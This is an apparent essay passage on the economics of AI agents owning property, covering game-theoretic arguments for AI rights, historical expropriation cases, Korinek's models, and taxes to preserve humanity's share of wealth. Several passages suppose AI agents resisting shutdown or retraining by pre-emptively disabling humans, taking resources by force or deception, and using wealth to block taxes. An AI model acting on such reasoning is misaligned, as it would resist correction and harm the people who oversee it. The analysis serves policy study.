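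Assadi's estimate of the overall risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar is also about 5% to 10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, which would widen the growth gap by only 0.15 percentage points if θ = 2. However, the estimate leaves out smaller losses, and Assadi expects that some people will still lose their property in wars and revolutions.

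### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein propose a different reason for AIs to keep the peace, which is that humans have something to sell. Their 2026 article in the *Virginia Law Review* models humans and AIs, with illustrative payoffs, as two players who can either attack or leave each other alone. An attack by humans can simply mean shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals.

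| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

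Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs into this game. A developer wants to replace an AI that spends computing time on its own goals, and the police and courts would support the developer. An AI that expects this has a reason to act first and disable humans so thoroughly that they cannot retaliate.

A treaty between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. AIs can make such trades only if they have the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose.

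Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the players are patient. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that means a discount rate below about 22% a year. An agent that expected its developer to replace it within two years, and didn't care about its successor, would discount the future by at least 50% a year, so it would prefer to attack.

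Patience therefore helps AI agents grow their wealth faster than humans do, but it also gives them a reason for peace by making future trade more valuable to them. This reason is weaker than in the game, because a patient agent could also invest whatever it captured.

Contracts don't remove the danger entirely, because a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help with this too, by showing that humans intend to cooperate.

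Salib explained in an interview with Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that the argument applies only to AIs of middling power. OpenAI could put GPT-4 into storage without worrying about revenge, because GPT-4 was too weak to fight back. But an AI that could easily defeat humans would lose little by attacking.

An agent could move from the middle range to the top as its wealth grew. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it might spend its money on weapons, political influence or research until it no longer needed peace. They propose laws that would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Fines could enforce such rules only against agents that owned property.

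### When humans have nothing to sell

The game also depends on humans having useful work to offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because humans don't need chips to live.

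AIs need energy. If energy were the scarce resource, an AI would do the work itself and have a reason to take the energy that keeps humans alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that once human labour has no value to AIs, attacking humans becomes the best strategy again. Humans could still sell land and other resources, but that trade would end when AIs had bought what they wanted.

The peace could also break down earlier, because in the model it lasts only if nobody knows which trade will be the last. If both sides knew when human labour would lose its value, neither would have a reason to keep the peace at the last trade. Knowing that, they would have no reason to keep it at the second-to-last trade either, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the date would therefore help humans.

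Under full automation, humans live off their property, so they must rely on Assadi's argument instead. Hanson took a similar view in 2009 in *Prefer Law To Values*, concluding that a law humans and robots can both accept matters most in the long run, more than agreement on the right values. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans.

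However, retirees abroad have other protection. Their own government can complain if the host country robs them, and the host usually wants more foreigners to bring their money. Humans would have no outside government to turn to, and AI agents that already owned most capital would have little need to attract more.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could also give them other good values. If engineers can do neither reliably, AI agents will obey the law only when it suits them. Patel therefore wants obeying the law to be in their interest, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*. He argues that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on present laws, contracts and property rights surviving. He expects thousands of firms to mix humans and AIs gradually, so that at first no single superintelligence decides whether to break with humanity.

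### Why human law might not bind AI agents

Several critics think economists take property rights for granted. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that ownership has not survived changes this large in the past.

Yudkowsky's comparison to the sea fits a superintelligence that needs nobody. It fits less well if many AI agents own things and depend on one another, because they, unlike the sea, would have property to protect. But they might protect only each other's property.

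Zvi also argues that AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, and that the economy might not work. But he thinks that with those rights, AIs would end up owning all the capital even if nobody stole from humans.

The researcher Jan Kulveit describes how humans could lose control without a war. As Zvi summarises the argument, the human shares of capital and useful military power both fall towards zero. Threats then stop working, and humans lose control of the state. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit complains that economists change a few numbers in their models of the future but assume that society's basic structure stays the same.

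*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the political part of this argument. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill all three roles, that reason disappears, and humans may lose influence over the government even if they keep the right to vote. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues more generally that the powerful would have less incentive to care about people.

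Humans could also lose property legally if a legislature that no longer depended on them taxed land so heavily that owners without other income had to sell. AI agents might not see such a tax as a threat to property in general, so Assadi's argument applies less to it than to outright theft.

People without political power sometimes keep their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that non-citizens and foreign companies own a great deal of property in countries where they cannot vote. Few governments tax away the value of that property, because their countries would lose the benefits of trading with the owners. Humans could rely on this protection only while they had something to offer in trade.

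### What history suggests

War Communism is Assadi's main example of what happens when property rights collapse. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

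Expropriation caused only part of this. The economic historian Alec Nove estimates that large-scale industrial output fell by about 80% between 1913 and 1921, but those years also included the First World War, two revolutions, a civil war and a foreign blockade. The grain seizures gave peasants a reason to plant less, but peasants were producers, so their response is weak evidence of what would happen if a government took property only from people who produced nothing.

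Land reform in Japan after the Second World War is closer to that case. The government forced absentee landlords to sell their land at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments nearly worthless. The tenants who received the land kept farming it with secure titles, and the economy grew quickly for decades. This supports Filan's view that a society can single out idle owners without destroying trust in property. But the landlords kept their political and civil rights and could earn a living in other ways.

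Both sides also cite the dispossession of Native Americans. According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and then sell the land they no longer needed under some pressure. Andrew Jackson abandoned this policy and drove out the Cherokees and other tribes. Assadi thinks Jackson's decision was a mistake even in purely selfish terms, because tribes further west no longer had reason to trust American promises, and the wars against them became costlier.

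Historians see less of a break between the two presidents. Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt, because they would then sell land. In 1802, the federal government had promised Georgia that it would end Indian land ownership there. The historian Claudio Saunt describes how planters, speculators and distant investors profited from the removals of the 1830s. For many of the people behind the policy, then, it was not a mistake.

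The Cherokees had done much of what Assadi hopes humans and AIs will do. They had adopted American farming and a written constitution, and in 1832 they won a Supreme Court case against Georgia's laws. In 1838 the army still expelled most of those who remained, and thousands died. White settlers did not conclude that their own land would be taken next.

Native Americans later lost more land through legal procedures. From 1887, Congress divided reservations into private plots and sold much of what was left over. Many who received plots then sold them or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native land shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, or about 2.2% a year. In a slowly growing economy, losses at that rate would shrink a group's wealth even if its members saved as much as everyone else.

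Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which total expropriation may have been profitable. Assadi gives two reasons: the gap in technology was enormous, and the Tasmanians had no authority that the British could negotiate with. Historians dispute the second. Colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s as sheep farming spread across their hunting grounds. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, then negotiated with the survivors and persuaded most of them to move to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that Robinson's promises amounted to a treaty, which the government broke. Thousands of people today belong to Tasmania's Aboriginal community, although Assadi describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct.

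The ability to negotiate was therefore not enough to protect the Tasmanians. Assadi can still point out that humans and AIs would begin within one legal system, unlike the British and the Tasmanians, but a shared legal system was not enough to protect the Cherokee.

Some conquerors let people keep their property because those people were useful. Assadi writes that when the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their farms into pasture, an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. This example supports Salib and Goldstein's argument more than Assadi's, because the farmers survived by producing something.

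Singling out a rich minority can also damage an economy without the damage being enough to end the practice. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which made its victims surrender everything they owned and often picked wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, who might be in prison when a debt fell due. Assadi's argument predicts this kind of damage, but the Inquisition continued for generations.

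### Whether a smaller human share is safer

As the human share of wealth shrinks, AI agents have less to gain by taking it. But humans also have less to defend it with, so taking it may become easier.

In an example from Salib and Goldstein, two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all wealth. Each would end up with 40% of the original wealth on average, so neither gains from war if a peaceful division gives it more than that. In general, if AI agents win with probability p and the conflict destroys a fraction c of all wealth, their expected share of the original wealth is p × (1 − c). On average, they gain from attacking only if this is more than the share they already own.

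| AI agents' chance of winning | Wealth destroyed | Attacking pays if humans own more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Human property is safer if the human share of wealth falls faster than the cost of taking it. At a growth gap of five percentage points, the human share takes 44 years to fall from 50% to 10%. Suppose AI agents move from the first row of the table to the third over that period. Attacking wouldn't be worthwhile at the start, because humans would own 50% and the agents would gain only if humans owned more than 60%. It would be worthwhile by the end, because humans would own 10% and the threshold would have fallen to 6%. If the agents then stayed in the third row, attacking would stop being worthwhile about eleven years later, when the human share fell below 6%.

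The danger is therefore greatest when AI agents become powerful before they become rich. Letting them earn and keep wages would shorten the time between the two by giving them a larger share of wealth sooner. It would also give them more money to spend on gaining power, which is why Salib and Goldstein want to restrict how they spend it.

The table compares only averages, as an agent with θ = 0 would. An agent with a higher θ cares more about losing its wealth than about adding to it, so it would need better odds before gambling on a war. An agent that is soon satiated may be safer for humans because it accumulates wealth more slowly at high returns and is less willing to take that gamble.

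Assadi's argument also includes the cost of a bad precedent. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth and AI agents could divide it among themselves without a fight. Each agent would get a one-time gain of about 1%. If the theft also gave each agent a 0.1% yearly risk of losing its own fortune, the expected loss would exceed the gain after about ten years. If humans owned half of all wealth, the theft would double each agent's fortune, and the same risk would take almost 700 years to cancel the gain.

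A small human share is thus much safer than a large one if AI agents believe that their own property could be taken next. If they are sure that only humans would ever lose property this way, the precedent does not threaten them, and even 1% of the world's wealth may be worth taking.

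## When a smaller share means a lower living standard, and what transfers can do

Even if AI agents respected every human property claim, a falling share of wealth could leave humans worse off. The supply of clothes, medicines and computing time can keep growing, so people who grow richer can buy more of these however rich AI agents become. But the supply of land is nearly fixed, so AI agents that want more of it must outbid others for it.

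### How richer people can end up with less

Suppose humans own 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and total wealth then grows to 1,000 while human wealth doubles to 198. The human share falls to about 20%. If machine-made goods cost the same as before, humans can buy twice as many. But if land remains a tenth of all wealth, its price rises tenfold, and the same fraction of a person's wealth buys a fifth as much land as before.

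The effect on living standards depends on what share of their budget people spend on scarce things. If human wealth doubles while total wealth grows tenfold, a household that always spends a fraction s of its budget on scarce things sees its living standard change by a factor of 2 × 10^(−s). A household that spends 10% on them ends up 59% better off. At 30% it is no better off, and at 50% it is 37% worse off. More generally, living standards grow at the growth rate of human wealth minus s times the growth rate of total wealth. If human wealth grows by 2% a year and total wealth by 7%, people who spend more than 29% of their budget on scarce things become poorer.

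That formula assumes that people can always make do with less land, but they need some to grow their food. In the example, a household that used to spend 5% of its income on the land that grows its food would have to spend 25%. One that used to spend more than 20% could no longer afford enough to eat.

People who already own land gain from the higher price, as long as they don't sell and spend the money. Tenants bear the whole increase.

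Energy is less scarce than land, because people can build more solar panels until they run out of places to put them. Political influence is scarcer, because one group can gain it only at another's expense. If influence were proportional to wealth, humans' share would fall from 99% to 20% in the example, even though their wealth would have doubled.

### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

The economist Anton Korinek has modelled how humans and AI agents would compete for a fixed resource. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, explains the idea for general readers. Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats both as entities that absorb resources and supply inputs. Humans need food, machines need electricity, and both can work.

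Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives the mathematics. A population of humans or machines grows when its members absorb more than they need for subsistence, and shrinks when they absorb less. In the simplest version,

output = land^α × (human work + machine work)^(1 − α)

where α is land's share of income. Suppose that α is one third, that there is one unit of land, and that each human does one unit of work and needs one unit of output to survive. Machines need the same upkeep but do three times as much work. The table shows where the two populations settle.

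| Who receives the income from land | Humans | Machines | Output | Wage per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in a world without machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Humans | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Half each | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.26 |
| Machines | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.22 |

In every case in the table, wages alone are too low for a human to live on, so the number of humans depends on who receives the income from land. If humans receive all of it, twice as many people can live as without machines, but if machines receive all of it, humans die out even without being attacked.

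Output is highest in the last row, where the machines work to maintain and copy one another. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. AI agents that wanted computing power could likewise buy chips and electricity from one another.

Korinek concludes that as machines keep improving, the value of human work and the number of humans both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds.

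**If AI agents have no property rights,** humans receive all the income from land. This would also be true if the machines were legally free but earned only enough for their upkeep, which Korinek describes as "emancipated but broke". As of late 2026, AI agents have no property rights in law. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give them such rights, because they think AIs with property would have less reason to attack humans. AI agents could also gain resources without any change in the law. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) includes outwitting humans and using force among the ways they could do so.

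This condition is stricter than the example requires. If humans receive half of the income from land, there are more of them than in a world without machines, and about 30% is enough to keep their number at 1. The danger is that they lose that income over time, for example by selling their land to more patient AI agents.

**AI agents have no use for the scarce resources that go into human consumption.** This condition would be hard to meet on Earth, where farms occupy close to half of the habitable land and much of that farmland could hold solar panels instead. It might hold if AI agents did nearly all their work in space. Competition for resources seems mild so far, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

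**This condition requires AI agents to need something that can't be produced without human labour.** Full automation rules this out. Human demand for live ballet would not be enough, because the AI agents themselves must need the product. A law could create such a need by requiring a human signature for certain acts, as Argentina's bill on AI-run companies would, but only while AI agents obeyed that law.

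The model also assumes that populations grow until everyone lives at subsistence. That describes self-copying software better than people, who have had fewer children as their countries became richer. Humans with a secure income from land might therefore stay few and grow rich. But whoever creates a new AI agent gains from its work, while everyone else pays more for land and energy, so the number of agents could grow faster than is good for those who already exist.

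Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble such agents, because they absorb more and more resources while their shareholders have little control. The Darden School of Business reports that these companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. The comparison is weaker for shares of wealth, because shareholders can still sell their stock and spend the money.

Living standards could also diverge among humans. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider a future in which the richest humans enhance themselves with new technology. These enhanced humans might then want as much land and energy as AI agents do, so a large human share of wealth would do little for other people.

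### Whether a smaller share is harmful in itself

Some supporters of legal rights for AI agents accept that the human share would fall but see no harm in it. In most economic models, people who own capital gain when new workers arrive, because trade, innovation and larger markets raise the value of what they own. On this view, billions of AI workers would make existing humans much richer, and a shortage of land is not an objection specific to AI, because human population growth would eventually cause one anyway. At just 1% growth a year, the human population would be about 10^43 times larger after 10,000 years.

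Zvi also thinks inequality is acceptable within a stable political order, and he would gladly let other people own galaxies if he became a thousand times richer. After that much growth, very small taxes could support everyone. If world output grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces today.

Patel disagrees, and thinks such extreme inequality is hard to justify even if everyone is rich. Zvi gives more weight to the objection that wealth buys power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not try to turn their money into political power, but says he can no longer claim this. A reader of the post added that property rights last only while most people feel they have a stake in the existing order. If so, the stable order that makes inequality acceptable may depend on limiting inequality.

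A patient AI agent might spend little on politics, since it could not reinvest money spent on lobbying. But it could outspend humans whenever a law threatened its wealth, as a tax on it to support humans would.

Statistics on inequality among humans would not show this loss of influence. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy in which humans and AI systems accumulate capital side by side and the human part gradually becomes negligible. Inequality among humans could fall as this happens.

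### How large a share a levy can preserve

Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of all wealth each year and gives it to humans. Humans get back whatever they pay, so a tax on AI-held wealth alone would have the same effect.

Let h be the human share of wealth. The levy adds τ × (1 − h) to it each year, while the growth gap subtracts Δg × h × (1 − h). The two cancel when

h = τ/Δg

A 1% levy therefore holds the human share at 20% when the gap is five percentage points. If the levy is at least as large as the gap, the human share rises towards 100%.

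| Yearly levy | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 2% | 100% | 40% | 13% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 31% |

The human share takes a long time to settle. With a 1% levy and a five-point gap, it takes 122 years to fall from 99% of all wealth to 50%, compared with 92 years without the levy.

The levy also makes humans richer in absolute terms. Suppose AI-held wealth would grow by 7% a year without the levy, and human wealth by 2%. With a 1% annual levy on AI-held wealth, both grow by 6% once the shares settle. AI agents then own four times as much as humans, so the levy adds 4% a year to human wealth.

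These results assume that owners keep consuming the same fraction of their wealth and that humans save everything they receive. If AI agents follow the Ramsey rule, a levy slows the growth of their wealth as much as an adviser's fee of the same size. With θ = 1, the formula is exact. With θ = 2, the levy holds the human share at 18% instead of 20%. With θ = 0.5, the agents save much less and the human share settles at 25%, but everyone's wealth grows more slowly.

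How much of the transfer humans save matters more. If they save half of it, their share of wealth settles at 11%, and if they save a tenth, at 2.4%. If they spend it all, their share falls towards zero, although they may live very well. By the time they own 1% of all wealth, the yearly transfer is about as large as everything they own. If a government then abolished the levy, they would lose nearly all of their income.

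Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study an extreme version of this, in which an AI owns all capital and humans consume only what a government collects from it. The government must choose between more consumption now and faster growth of the capital it taxes. If θ = 1 for both humans and the AI, the best yearly tax rate on the AI's capital equals the human discount rate, whatever the AI's goals are. For example, if humans discount the future at about 4% a year, the best rate is about 4%. The tax lowers the AI's return on capital, but this does not change the fraction the AI spends on its own goals, because that fraction does not depend on the return when θ = 1.

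The best tax is higher if human satiation is stronger, because people in the future will be so much richer that a higher tax now would hurt them little. Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11% if humans have θ = 2 and capital would grow by 20% a year before tax.

### Comparing the instruments

Suppose that the return is 20%, AI agents reinvest everything, and human wealth grows by 10% a year, so the gap in growth rates is ten percentage points. The table shows how much different policies would collect from an AI agent with 100 units of wealth, assuming that humans save what they receive.

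| Policy | Paid to humans each year | Long-run human share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tax on consumption | 0 | 0% |
| 10% tax on returns | 2 | 20% |
| 2% tax on wealth | 2 | 20% |
| Tax that takes all income from natural resources | 1 | 10% |
| New shares worth 1% of every firm, given to humans | 1 | 10% |
| Duty to spend 10% of wealth | 0 | Stays where it is |

Economists usually prefer to tax consumption, because a constant tax on it does not discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood recommend such taxes while humans still do most of the consuming. But an AI agent that reinvests everything would pay nothing, so the tax would only move money between humans. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing the AI's capital once AI systems absorb much of the economy's output for their own purposes. Zvi warns that taxing only human spending would speed up the loss of human influence. Tax officials would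 also struggle to tell an AI agent's consumption from its investment, since the same processors can be used for either.

Taxes on capital do reach reinvested income, but they slow growth. Trammell and Patel expect the slowdown to be larger after full automation, when growth depends mainly on accumulating machines. They would still use a progressive tax on capital, because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. They especially favour taxing large inheritances, since people save less for their heirs than for themselves. An inheritance tax would do little to limit the wealth of AI agents, because they might never die.

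What governments tax matters too. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a small unit of text, and some economists want to tax each token. Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from such a tax to shrink relative to the economy. Software is easy to copy, so most income would eventually go to the owners of the computers and robots that run it.

A tax on land cannot reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. In Korinek's model, it could also replace the ban on AI property, because humans who received enough of the rent would survive no matter who owned the land. The tax can raise no more than natural resources earn. If they earn 5% of income and the return on wealth is 20%, a government could collect at most 1% of wealth a year. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things that nobody can produce more of, such as radio spectrum and orbital slots.

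A government could also create such scarcity. In *Plan A*, a scenario that Growiec and colleagues describe, countries cap robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. The permits would earn income much as land does, and the cap would slow the growth of AI-held wealth.

Trammell and Patel suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. This could close the growth gap, but the money would not go to humans unless AI agents bought something from them. Zvi expects enormous waste and doubts that anyone could define what counts as spending. An AI agent whose goal was to build copies of itself could meet the requirement by doing what it would have done anyway.

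Giving everyone shares in companies avoids some of these problems. Growiec and colleagues call this universal basic capital and describe a proposal under which large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund that everyone owned equally. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a similar proposal for a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Korinek and Lockwood point out that the shares also work as insurance, because they become valuable if AI transforms the economy and cost little if it doesn't.

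A single grant of stock would not hold the human share of wealth constant. If a fund with 20% of all wealth paid out 2% of its assets each year while AI agents reinvested everything, its share would fall to 10% in about 40 years. To prevent that decline, firms would have to keep issuing new stock to the fund. Growiec and colleagues also argue that people should not be able to sell their holdings. Cash transfers are ineffective at preserving a share of wealth because recipients can spend the capital, and a ban on sales would prevent this. Korinek's proposal for a "human reservation" of restricted property rights could do the same for land.

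### Capital flight and enforcement

An investor can escape a national tax by putting all new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider someone with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The other country would have twice as much of that capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or a little over two years at 20%. Automated factories could also move to places with few workers, or to international waters and space.

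Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on US payments to foreign banks that hid Americans' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked partly because a haven with few people has a small economy. After full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help countries monitor one another and keep their promises.

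Zvi thinks a worldwide wealth tax would be workable if the major powers wanted one, since they could control the movement of capital and pressure smaller countries. But he expects a wealth tax in California alone to drive technology companies away. Growiec and colleagues mention basing a firm's contributions on its sales within the country, which are harder to move. That would work while firms sold mainly to people, but not if AI agents traded mostly with one another elsewhere.

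Corporate taxes already apply to owners that are not human, so a government could tax a company that an AI agent controls without recognising the agent as a person. But Korinek and Lockwood note that these taxes let firms deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital. A tax meant to keep up with the growing wealth of patient AI agents would have to include that return.

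In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asks why AI systems beyond human control would let humans tax them, and doubts that taxation would mean much then. Weinzierl is less worried if humans remain in control, because most countries already tax capital and doing so helps people accept the economic system as legitimate.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some political power even if their labour were no longer useful, because technology may enable many of them to cause great destruction. Kulveit replied that biological weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to want fewer humans.

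Patience makes the problem harder, because the agents whose saving makes a levy necessary would also give up the largest share of their wealth to avoid it. For an agent with θ = 1 and a time preference of 5%, paying a 1% levy forever is as bad as losing 18% of its wealth at once. For an agent with a time preference of 1%, it is as bad as losing 63%, because that agent cares much more about how large its fortune will be in a century.

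A public fund could acquire its first shares before this conflict arises. AI systems now own nothing, so a government that wanted shares in AI companies would bargain only with other humans. Korinek and Lockwood think early public holdings could become a basis for sharing the gains later. The fund would still need AI agents to respect its ownership once they had the power to ignore it.
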